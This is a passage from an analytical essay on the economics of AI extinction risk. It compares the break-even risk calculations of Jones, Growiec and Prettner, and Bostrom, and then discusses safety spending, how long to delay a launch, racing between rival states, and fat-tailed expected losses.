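| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6.92 | 6.39 | 6.77 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.50 | 6.32 | 6.45 | 2.0% |

At a 3% risk of extinction, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would go ahead, because Proceed has an expected utility of 7.71 and Hold back has 6.50. A planner with a risk aversion of 2 would also go ahead (6.57 against 6.39), but one with a risk aversion of 3 would hold back (6.25 against 6.32).

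Both of Jones's changes lower the break-even risk. If the planner values a year of life at six years of today's consumption but still values every extra unit of consumption equally, the risk falls from 82% to 53%. Switching to log utility then lowers it to 18%.

In the same table, the choice of pooling rule affects the decision only for the planner with a risk aversion of 2. The rules in the previous section gave results from 2.6% to 14%. A planner with log utility would go ahead at any of these figures, and one with a risk aversion of 3 would hold back at all of them.

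The break-even risks also depend on the disputed growth rate. If the rapid branch grows by 4.5% a year instead of 10%, they fall to 6.5%, 3.1% and 1.5%, which leaves the middle planner almost indifferent at a 3% risk. Raising growth above 10% has much less effect. Even infinite consumption in the rapid branch would raise the middle planner's break-even risk only from 5.6% to 6.4%. Valuing a year of life at 4.5 years of consumption instead of six gives break-even risks of 22%, 7.2% and 2.6%, so each planner would still make the same choice at a 3% risk.

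### Which risk aversion to use

The answer depends heavily on the value of *γ*. Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, which they say most of the estimates they cite support. Their limits on acceptable risk are far lower than Jones's, and are below 1% once risk aversion reaches 1.5.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gets lower values of *γ* in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. In the studies he uses, the value of a statistical life rises by about 5–10% when people become 10% richer, an elasticity of 0.5 to 1. This elasticity equals *γ* + 1/*v* in Jones's utility function, so with *v* at 6, *γ* must be about 0.3 to 0.8. If *γ* is 0.5, the break-even risk in the running example would be 33%.

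This is a serious challenge to the cautious results, because it relies on the same kind of evidence Jones uses to value a year of life. But those studies measure how people respond to small risks of their own death, at incomes near today's. They provide little evidence of how much people would value consuming twelve times as much. Growiec and Prettner raise a related problem. In these models, one number determines both how people spread their consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody knows whether the two are linked.

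The formula also gives wrong results for poor people. At *γ* = 2, utility is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or roughly $5,700 a year on Jones's figures. Taken literally, this implies that many people alive today would be better off dead. A collapse in which everyone survives on a tenth of today's consumption would have a utility of −3, which is worse than extinction. These conclusions are clearly wrong, so a planner who wants to include lesser catastrophes needs a different formula for low consumption.

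A planner deciding for everyone also has to choose whose consumption to start from. At *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to an average American, but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. At a 2% hazard, the average American would never start the AI, but the poorer person would want to run it for about five years. The richer person would refuse to start it even at 1%. Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might therefore tolerate more risk from AI. He also suggested that the entrepreneurs building it may accept gambles that the average person would not.

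### Other limits of the method

In Jones's models, the growth also arrives as soon as the risk does. Jones (2026) doubts this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that the tasks AI can't yet do will delay the large economic gains, while damage to a single vital part of the economy could quickly do great harm. In his faster simulations, growth starts at about 2% a year and takes decades to reach double digits. If people face the whole extinction risk at the start but wait 20 years for 10% growth, the break-even risk in his second model falls from 4.9% to 2.3% for *γ* = 2.

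Comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it leaves out the option of waiting to make it safer first. Jones acknowledges this, and suggests that his calculations apply once people can't reduce the risk any further. So if the risk is below the break-even level, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting could be better still.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying. In his second model, losing a tenth of the population leaves every later generation a tenth smaller, so the expected long-run losses are equal too. In reality, the survivors could make up the loss by having more children. Jones notes that many people see the two cases as different, and that a planner who gave extra weight to everyone dying together might accept less risk than his figures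 suggest.

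## Why published limits on acceptable risk differ so widely

Published limits on the extinction risk worth accepting from AI differ by a factor of more than 80,000. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones gets a limit of about 5% if AI raises growth but doesn't change death rates. Growiec and Prettner get about 0.001% with the same risk aversion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates that superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today at any risk below 97%.

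| | Limit | With AI, if people survive | Without AI | Whose lives count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 4.9% | 10% growth | 2% growth | Present and future people, discounted |
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.001% | 30% growth | 1.75% growth | Present and future people, discounted |
| Bostrom | 97% | 1,400 more years of life | 40 more years of life | People alive now, no discounting |

None of these limits depends on how dangerous AI actually is. The gaps come entirely from how each calculation values the outcomes.

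### A year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. In the other, AI takes over, and either it is misaligned and everyone dies at once, or it is aligned and consumption grows by 30% a year forever. They add up utility over all future years, discounted at 3% a year, and find the probability of misalignment at which the two futures are equally good. Jones uses the same break-even formula but assumes 10% growth, so their 30% ought to justify more risk.

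Growiec and Prettner's limit is lower because of where they set the zero point of utility, the level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. With a risk aversion of 2, their utility function is 1 − 1/*C*, which is zero when consumption *C* equals 1. They describe that level as minimum subsistence and also give death a utility of zero, so their limit depends on how far above subsistence people live today.

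Their results imply a ratio of today's consumption to the subsistence minimum. If *C* is that ratio, total utility is 33.3 − 21.1/*C* without a takeover and 33.3 − 3.0/*C* after a good takeover, so the break-even risk is about 0.54/*C*. Their table puts that risk at 0.0000115, so *C* is about 47,000. The same value reproduces their results for risk aversions of 1 and 1.5. It looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put the subsistence minimum at one dollar a year.

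With this utility function, a year of life is worth *C* − 1 years of consumption, or about 47,000, compared with six in Jones. At an average consumption of $40,000, a year of life is worth $1.9 billion instead of about $250,000.

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | 3.2 | Anything short of certain extinction |
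| 1 | 45% | 10.8 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the value of a year of life. At a risk aversion of 2, the limit rises to 7.8%. This is higher than Jones's 4.9%, mostly because growth is faster. The zero point therefore explains the whole gap between the two papers.

The value assigned to a year of life also explains most of the apparent effect of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner call their results "extremely sensitive to humanity's level of risk aversion", and their limit falls by a factor of about 40,000 as risk aversion rises from 1 to 2. But they keep the zero point fixed, so raising risk aversion also raises the value of a year of life from 11 years of consumption to 47,000. If that value stays at six years of consumption, the same rise in risk aversion lowers the limit by a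 factor of less than eight.

In the running example, the planner with a risk aversion of 2 had a break-even risk of 5.6%. If a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, the break-even risk would be 0.0008%, and the planner would turn down a risk of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%).

Jones's zero point implies that many poor people alive today would be better off dead, which is a good reason to want a lower one. But at a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, equals today's consumption divided by zero-point consumption, minus one. Choosing the zero point therefore also sets the value of life. A zero point at a subsistence level of $800 a year, for example, would make a year of life worth 49 years of consumption, or about $2 million, and give a limit on acceptable risk of 1.1%.

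Growiec and Prettner also note that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths. A planner who gives extinction extra weight for this reason should choose that weight deliberately, because a zero point picked for other reasons could make the weight almost any size.

### Risking 40 years of life for 1,400

Bostrom's calculation leaves economic growth out. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy rises as long as

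(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

With Bostrom's inputs, Jones's model gives almost the same limit on acceptable risk as Bostrom's. At 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, Jones's original limit is 4.9%. Cutting the death rate after AI from 1% to 0.07% a year raises it to 50%. Then removing the discount rate and counting only people already alive raises it to 93%. Finally, assuming people would live 40 years without AI, instead of 100, raises it to 97%, and at that point the growth rate hardly affects the limit.

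Bostrom's 97% is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also expects few people to accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

In his later models, each extra year is therefore worth less as lives get longer. With the curvature he takes from health economics, the value of a lifespan of *L* years is proportional to *L*^0.74. Using this value in the simple calculation lowers the limit only to 93%, because 40 years are still worth just 7% as much as 1,400. The curvature is also mild. Someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, which many people would surely refuse.

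The value of extra years would fall much faster if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value more life, but it is little evidence of how they would value a thousandth year.

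Life expectancy is also an average, and the risk worth accepting differs between people. If the treatments add 20 years, someone with 10 years left gains on average if the risk is below 67%, but someone with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22%. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict here, and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

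That argument works only if those people get the treatments. Suppose a tenth of the survivors live another 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40. The average is 176 years, so the formula allows a risk of up to 77%. But for nine people in ten, any risk lowers life expectancy. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the people who build the technology might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

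In a footnote, he lets *x* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain. A defender of the calculation could answer that killing people by lottery is different from allowing a risky technology, or that a shared risk treats everyone more equally. Even so, the second bargain leaves survivors who could rebuild.

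The 40-year figure also assumes that nothing else will greatly extend people's lives. If ordinary research had a one-in-four chance of producing the same treatments in time, people would have about 380 years left on average without superintelligence, and the limit would fall to 73%.

### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom reduces most of what people want to their own well-being. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a lifespan of 1,000 years. He has no survey to support this, and people who are old or ill might answer differently. But if he is roughly right, a limit based on lifespan is a poor guide to what people would choose.

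Bostrom does consider how much people care about each other. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true for timing, but people also want others to outlive them. Someone who dies of old age usually leaves family behind, whereas extinction would kill the family too. The formula leaves out this difference because it counts only the years each person loses.

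Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, but a surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Calculating a break-even risk can't settle this objection, because a gamble may be good for people who never agreed to take it.

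### When future people lower the limit and when they raise it

Haggstrom's other main objection is that the paper considers only people alive today, which surprised him because much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the far future. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves future generations for later work. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown a conclusion that policymakers may still draw from the paper. The restriction strongly affects the result.

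Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 40,000 years at its present size. Counting future people then adds 40,000 years of life for each person alive now. If AI changes neither the number of future people nor the length of their lives, the limit falls from 97% to 1 − 40,040/41,400, or 3.3%. A longer future would bring the limit closer to zero.

But if AI also made future people live 35 times as long, with as many births as before, the total would rise in the same proportion as for people alive today, and the limit would return to 97%. Counting future people therefore lowers the acceptable risk when only the present generation gains much from AI, but may leave it high when every later generation gains too.

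The same distinction explains the results of Jones's model when the planner gives more weight to the future. The table assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% and has no effect on death rates. The discount rate accounts for both deaths and births.

| Discount rate | Limit at a risk aversion of 2 | Limit at a risk aversion of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 75% |

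At a risk aversion of 2, utility has a ceiling, and even an economy growing at 2% eventually gets close to it. Faster growth gets people there sooner, so the gain is temporary. The total gain over all future years never exceeds 40 units of utility, even with no discounting. Extinction would destroy a future worth about 325 units at a 2% discount rate and almost 7,000 at 0.1%, so a planner who discounts the future less accepts less risk.

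Log utility has no upper bound, and the gap in utility between the faster-growing economy and the slower one keeps widening. A more patient planner gives more weight to later years, when the gap is larger, and so accepts more risk. This result depends on the difference in growth rates lasting forever, which is hard to believe of any real economy.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table supports this for log utility. With 30% growth, the limit rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. But at a risk aversion of 2, the same change lowers the limit from about 0.0013% to 0.0002%.

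Longer lives can reverse the effect of patience even when utility has a ceiling. This is why Jones's limit on acceptable risk is 91% for a singularity that also halves mortality. Allowing for births and deaths, the discount rate in that case is 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it. The future with AI is therefore worth about 11 times as much, which makes the limit 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

Discounting has the opposite effect on Bostrom's result, because most of the 1,400 years of life he assumes after a successful launch are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3%, expected remaining life is worth 18.2 years without superintelligence and 32.6 years after a successful launch. This lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, even though the calculation still counts only people alive now.

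The discount rate also determines how bad a late extinction is. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a risk aversion of 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. This is almost the same calculation as their 0.28% limit on the risk of immediate extinction, because a year of life 196 years from now counts for 0.28% of a year today. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would insist on about 3,570 years. Anyone who thinks the deaths of people born in 200 years matter as much as deaths today should reject the 3% rate and any limit that depends on it.

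### How to check a published limit

Readers can check most published limits with a few questions:

- **How much is a year of life worth?** For an average American, evidence from people's own choices suggests about four to six years of consumption. A model that gives hundreds or thousands needs a separate argument for it.
- **What is the probability conditional on?** Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% is the chance of misalignment once AI has taken over. If a takeover has a 25% chance of happening, that corresponds to an overall extinction risk of 0.07%.
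- **What would happen without AI?** A limit will be too high if the alternative leaves out economic growth or medical progress that people would get anyway.
- **Who gains, and for how long?** An average can hide people who bear the risk and get nothing. Whether later generations also gain can decide if valuing the future raises or lowers the limit.
- **What does the discount rate include?** The 2% in Jones's main results includes a 1% death rate. Growiec and Prettner explain that population growth can be subtracted from their rate and a constant background risk of extinction added to it. Their 3% could therefore represent a 4% rate with population growth of 1%.
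- **Are the units right?** At one point, Growiec and Prettner's text gives the limit for a risk aversion of 1.5 as 0.0028%. The table entry is a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, the figure they use in their later discussion.

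## Deciding how much to spend on safety and how long to wait

A planner can also make AI safer before going ahead, by spending money or taking more time. In the running example, the planner with a risk aversion of 3 turns down a 3% risk of extinction but would accept 2%. That planner needs to know how much money or time it would take to remove a third of the risk.

### How much safety spending is worth

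In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to cut back on economic activity, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP.

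At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the danger by just enough to make up for the lost consumption. Jones writes this condition as

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, *δ* is the extinction risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for the average American. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes a risk of 1% and guesses that *η* is at least 0.01. With *η* at 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8% of GDP.

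For a fuller estimate, Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice in his model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model with 10 million random draws of the uncertain inputs, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in nearly all the others.

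These large figures seem to come from a mistake about units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000, and this spending removes only a third of it. The model treats ten years as one period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of spending as one. Counting the full cost makes the best amount zero in Jones's main case. With the running example's 3% risk, the best amount is about 2.7% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk only to 2.75%. The 1.8% figure likewise makes sense as a share of a single year's GDP, equivalent to 0.18% a year for a decade.

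With or without this correction, how much to spend on safety depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Under Jones's assumptions, cutting the risk from 3% to 2% would cost about 16% of GDP a year for ten years, but under other assumptions it would be cheap.

### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify the spending?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in four steps:

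- The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- A discount rate of 7% a year over ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes the cost-benefit test with cautious inputs, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

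The 0.1-point figure is their judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the programme could be scaled up at the same cost per point, removing a full percentage point of risk would cost $4 trillion, or about 1.4% of US GDP a year for ten years. Under Jones's assumptions, the same reduction would cost more than ten times as much.

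Most of the programme's money also goes to other dangers. AI gets up to $10 billion, which would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Good safety research could plausibly do that, but it is less clear whether another $100 billion would achieve anything.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to use this method instead of arguments about the huge number of people who might live in the future. They say those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject them. But someone can think that human extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves and still put a limit on what governments may demand of people today. Such a person would want to spend more than Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports. However, a finance ministry couldn't work out from this view alone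 how much risk a billion dollars has to remove.

Simple cost-benefit analysis also breaks down when society faces several possible catastrophes, because decisions about them affect each other, as Martin and Pindyck (2017) explain in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*. For example, people might be willing to give up 30% of their income to avoid any one of four disasters, but they can't pay that much for all four.

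In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome objects to valuing lives by what people would pay to protect them, without adjusting for their wealth. His subject is climate policy, where the victims are often poor. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so for AI the objection matters mainly in deciding how much to spend and who should pay.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

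Besides his 97% threshold, Bostrom calculates how long to delay superintelligence if safety research lowers the risk. While people wait, they keep dying of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year, compared with 0.07% after a successful launch. If the risk of a fatal launch is *P* and falls at a rate *r*, waiting a little longer raises the life expectancy of people alive today as long as

*rP* > 2.5% × (1 − *P*) − 0.07%.

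The left side is how fast the risk is falling, in percentage points a year. The right side is roughly the chance of dying within the year and missing a launch that would have gone well. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

At the 3% risk of the running example, the risk would have to fall by more than about 54% a year to justify any delay. Higher risks justify longer waits, as these results from Bostrom show:

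| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If it falls by 90% a year, less than two years of work removes nearly all of it. The longest waits are best at intermediate rates, when safety work reduces the risk enough to justify waiting but takes years to do so.

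Discounting the future lengthens many of these waits. At a discount rate of 3%, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once.

The rule can also favour launching at a very high risk. A critic in *The go/no-go model is not meant to show…*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 97% threshold, gives the example of a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. Under the rule, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to 4%, but about 70% of the people alive today would die before the launch, and average remaining life would fall from 774 years to 414.

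A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the danger of launching against the background risk of extinction from other causes. The Metaculus forecast of about a 2% chance of extinction by 2100 implies a background risk of roughly 0.03% a year. If the launch risk starts at 3% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Binder's model is about 23 years, until the launch risk is down to 0.26%, while Bostrom's rule gives no wait.

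Safety progress may also come in bursts. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. His advice is to develop AGI quickly and then take time before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has seen yet, and on the system doing no serious harm while researchers study it.

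### Learning before and after launch

A planner can do better by using safety test results to decide when to launch than by choosing a date in advance. In another of Bostrom's models, the planner starts out thinking that seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely, with an average of 50%. The system takes a series of safety tests, and its chance of failing each one equals its current risk. Before any safety work, passing a test would lower the estimated risk to about 20%, and failing would raise it to 80%. The planner can launch early after several passes and keep working after several fails. But Bostrom notes that such tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they would be little help to a planner who needs to know whether the risk is 2% or 3%.

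Waiting to learn more about a technology is more valuable when people can't undo the harm it might do. As Jones notes, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) showed that delay can be the best policy for a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case, because no one could reverse it, whereas a planner who waits can still go ahead later.

However, people learn little by waiting if they can discover the harms only by using the technology. Gans (2025) argues that faster adoption can then be better because it reveals problems sooner, and that the case for adopting faster is stronger when people can reverse the adoption.

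A version of the running example shows when each argument applies. Suppose the extinction risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, so the average is 8%. The planner with a risk aversion of 2 would hold back, because the average is above their break-even risk of 5.6%. But suppose a small trial would reveal the true risk while carrying only a twentieth of it, or 0.4% on average. Running the trial, then going ahead only if the risk turned out to be 1%, has an expected utility of 6.52, compared with 6.39 for holding back and 6.23 for going ahead without a trial.

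If a single misaligned system could take over the world, though, the small trial would carry the full 8% risk, and the planner would learn the answer too late. Learning from use works well for harms that start small, such as fraud or lost jobs. It helps prevent extinction only if weaker systems go wrong in the same ways as stronger ones, but without killing everyone.

### Can faster growth shorten a dangerous period?

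Waiting can also add to the danger if living with today's technology is itself risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can then make long-term survival more likely. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Moving through each stage twice as fast therefore halves the risk at that stage, even if the hazard rate rises for a while. Stopping at any stage would eventually be fatal, because the hazard rate would never fall.

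Faster growth helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that it might, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety, as in Jones's models. In their model, the hazard rate first rises with technology and later falls. But if risk aversion is 1 or less, people never give up enough consumption, and humanity eventually dies out.

The main simulation uses a risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving it and everything after. A sudden leap that skips ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the risks people attribute to AI. If the leap came from an AI with more than a 1.1% chance of killing everyone on arrival, the overall chance of survival would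 fall.

The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from each advance, because faster growth then doesn't necessarily lower the total risk. Faster growth raises the total risk if making several advances at once is more dangerous than spreading them out. Bostrom's launch risk and the risk in Jones's second model both come with the arrival of AI, so developing AI sooner wouldn't reduce them.

Some safety work also takes time no matter how fast the economy grows. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Humanity can survive if technology advances slowly, but catastrophe is certain if it advances too fast.

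Their more optimistic results also assume that governments balance consumption and safety well, though they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments are nowhere near doing so. Their case concerns faster progress across the board, and they don't oppose regulating risky technologies, so someone could accept their case and still want to slow down AI.

### When a rival may go ahead anyway

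So far, we have assumed that if the planner holds back, nobody builds transformative AI. If a rival may build it, holding back no longer removes the risk. Suppose a rival country's AI would carry the same 3% chance of extinction, and its growth would benefit nobody else. Without a rival, the planner with a risk aversion of 3 would hold back. If going first would stop the rival's project, the planner should go ahead once the rival is more than about 33% likely to proceed. But if the rival would launch regardless and the two risks add up, going ahead still adds about 3 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the planner should hold back. A rival's plans are therefore a good reason to build AI only if building it replaces or reduces the rival's risk.

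The rival's choice may also depend on what the planner does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that both states lose control of the AI. If the winner paused to make its AI safe, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The harm from losing control is *C*.

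For two equally capable states with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive then give three ranges:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
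| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

In the middle range, both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but each has to trust the other. If winning is worth only half as much, the limits of this range fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. If one state has a clear lead, it may want to pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

The running example gives a rough idea of *C*. Suppose the winner gets rapid growth and the loser gets ordinary growth. With a risk aversion of 2, winning adds 0.52 units of utility and extinction subtracts 6.39, so *C* is about 12 and the state should pause even if its rival races. With log utility, *C* is about 3.3, and the state should pause only if its rival does. But if the winner would dominate the loser and make life in the losing state half as good, *C* falls below 1 with either level of risk aversion, and both states race. So people who agree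 about the extinction risk can still disagree about racing if they disagree about how bad it would be to lose.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that people are worried, but weak evidence that a government would give up a lead. Their model also has each state choose only once, but a real government could pause for a few months, see what its rival does and decide again.

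The leading country or company can pause without an agreement until its rivals catch up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, because the pause ends by itself and nobody has to enforce it. But he puts the current lead at a few months. That might be long enough for the seven-month wait for a 5% risk that halves every year, but not for the 9.4-year wait for a 50% risk that falls by a tenth every year. A wait that long would need an agreement between rivals, with inspectors to check that the largest data centres stay idle. Even then, chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly and dangerously when the pause ended.

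## When very unlikely outcomes dominate the expected value

So far the planner has weighed probabilities of a few per cent against outcomes of limited value. Maximizing expected utility leads to much stranger choices once the planner includes outcomes that are far less likely but far better or worse, because a one-in-a-billion outcome can determine the decision. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how this could happen with climate change, and listed "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers that might raise the same problem.

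### How an expected loss can become infinite

Suppose a planner has a risk aversion of 2 and a utility of 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. We ignore death for now, so consumption can fall as low as we like. Each disaster in the table leaves people with a tenth of the consumption left by the one above it. The table gives two sets of probabilities, one that falls slowly as the disasters get worse and one that falls fast.

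| Consumption left (today = 1) | Utility lost | Slow: probability | Slow: expected loss | Fast: probability | Fast: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.04% | 0.40 | 1 in 10⁸ | 0.00001 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 0.008% | 0.80 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

In the slow version, each disaster is a fifth as likely as the last but does about ten times as much damage, so the expected loss doubles at every step. If the list goes on forever, the total expected loss is infinite, even though the chance of any disaster is only 1.25%. Statisticians call this a fat tail. In the fast version, the tail is thin, and the planner can ignore everything after the second row.

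Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that we should expect a fat tail whenever we have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data. Suppose consumption growth over the next two centuries follows a bell curve. If we know the curve's average and spread exactly, a result five standard deviations below average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. In practice we have to estimate the spread from past data, and the true spread may be wider than those data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve with fatter tails. With about ten observations' worth of information, the chance of the same result rises to about 1 in 3,700. More data would lower that chance, but no finite amount would make the tail thin.

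Because growth compounds, each further step below average growth divides consumption by the same factor. For anyone with positive risk aversion, it also multiplies the value of one more unit of consumption by a fixed factor. The probability falls by a smaller and smaller proportion at each step, so eventually the value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and people today should give up nearly everything to guarantee their descendants a little more. If risk aversion is above 1, the expected loss is infinite too. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

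Ordinary data can't easily show whether we face a fat tail or a thin one. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two curves that both give a 15% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. For warming above 12°C, the fat-tailed curve gives a 0.8% chance and the thin-tailed curve gives 3 in 10 billion.

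### What happens when the loss has a limit

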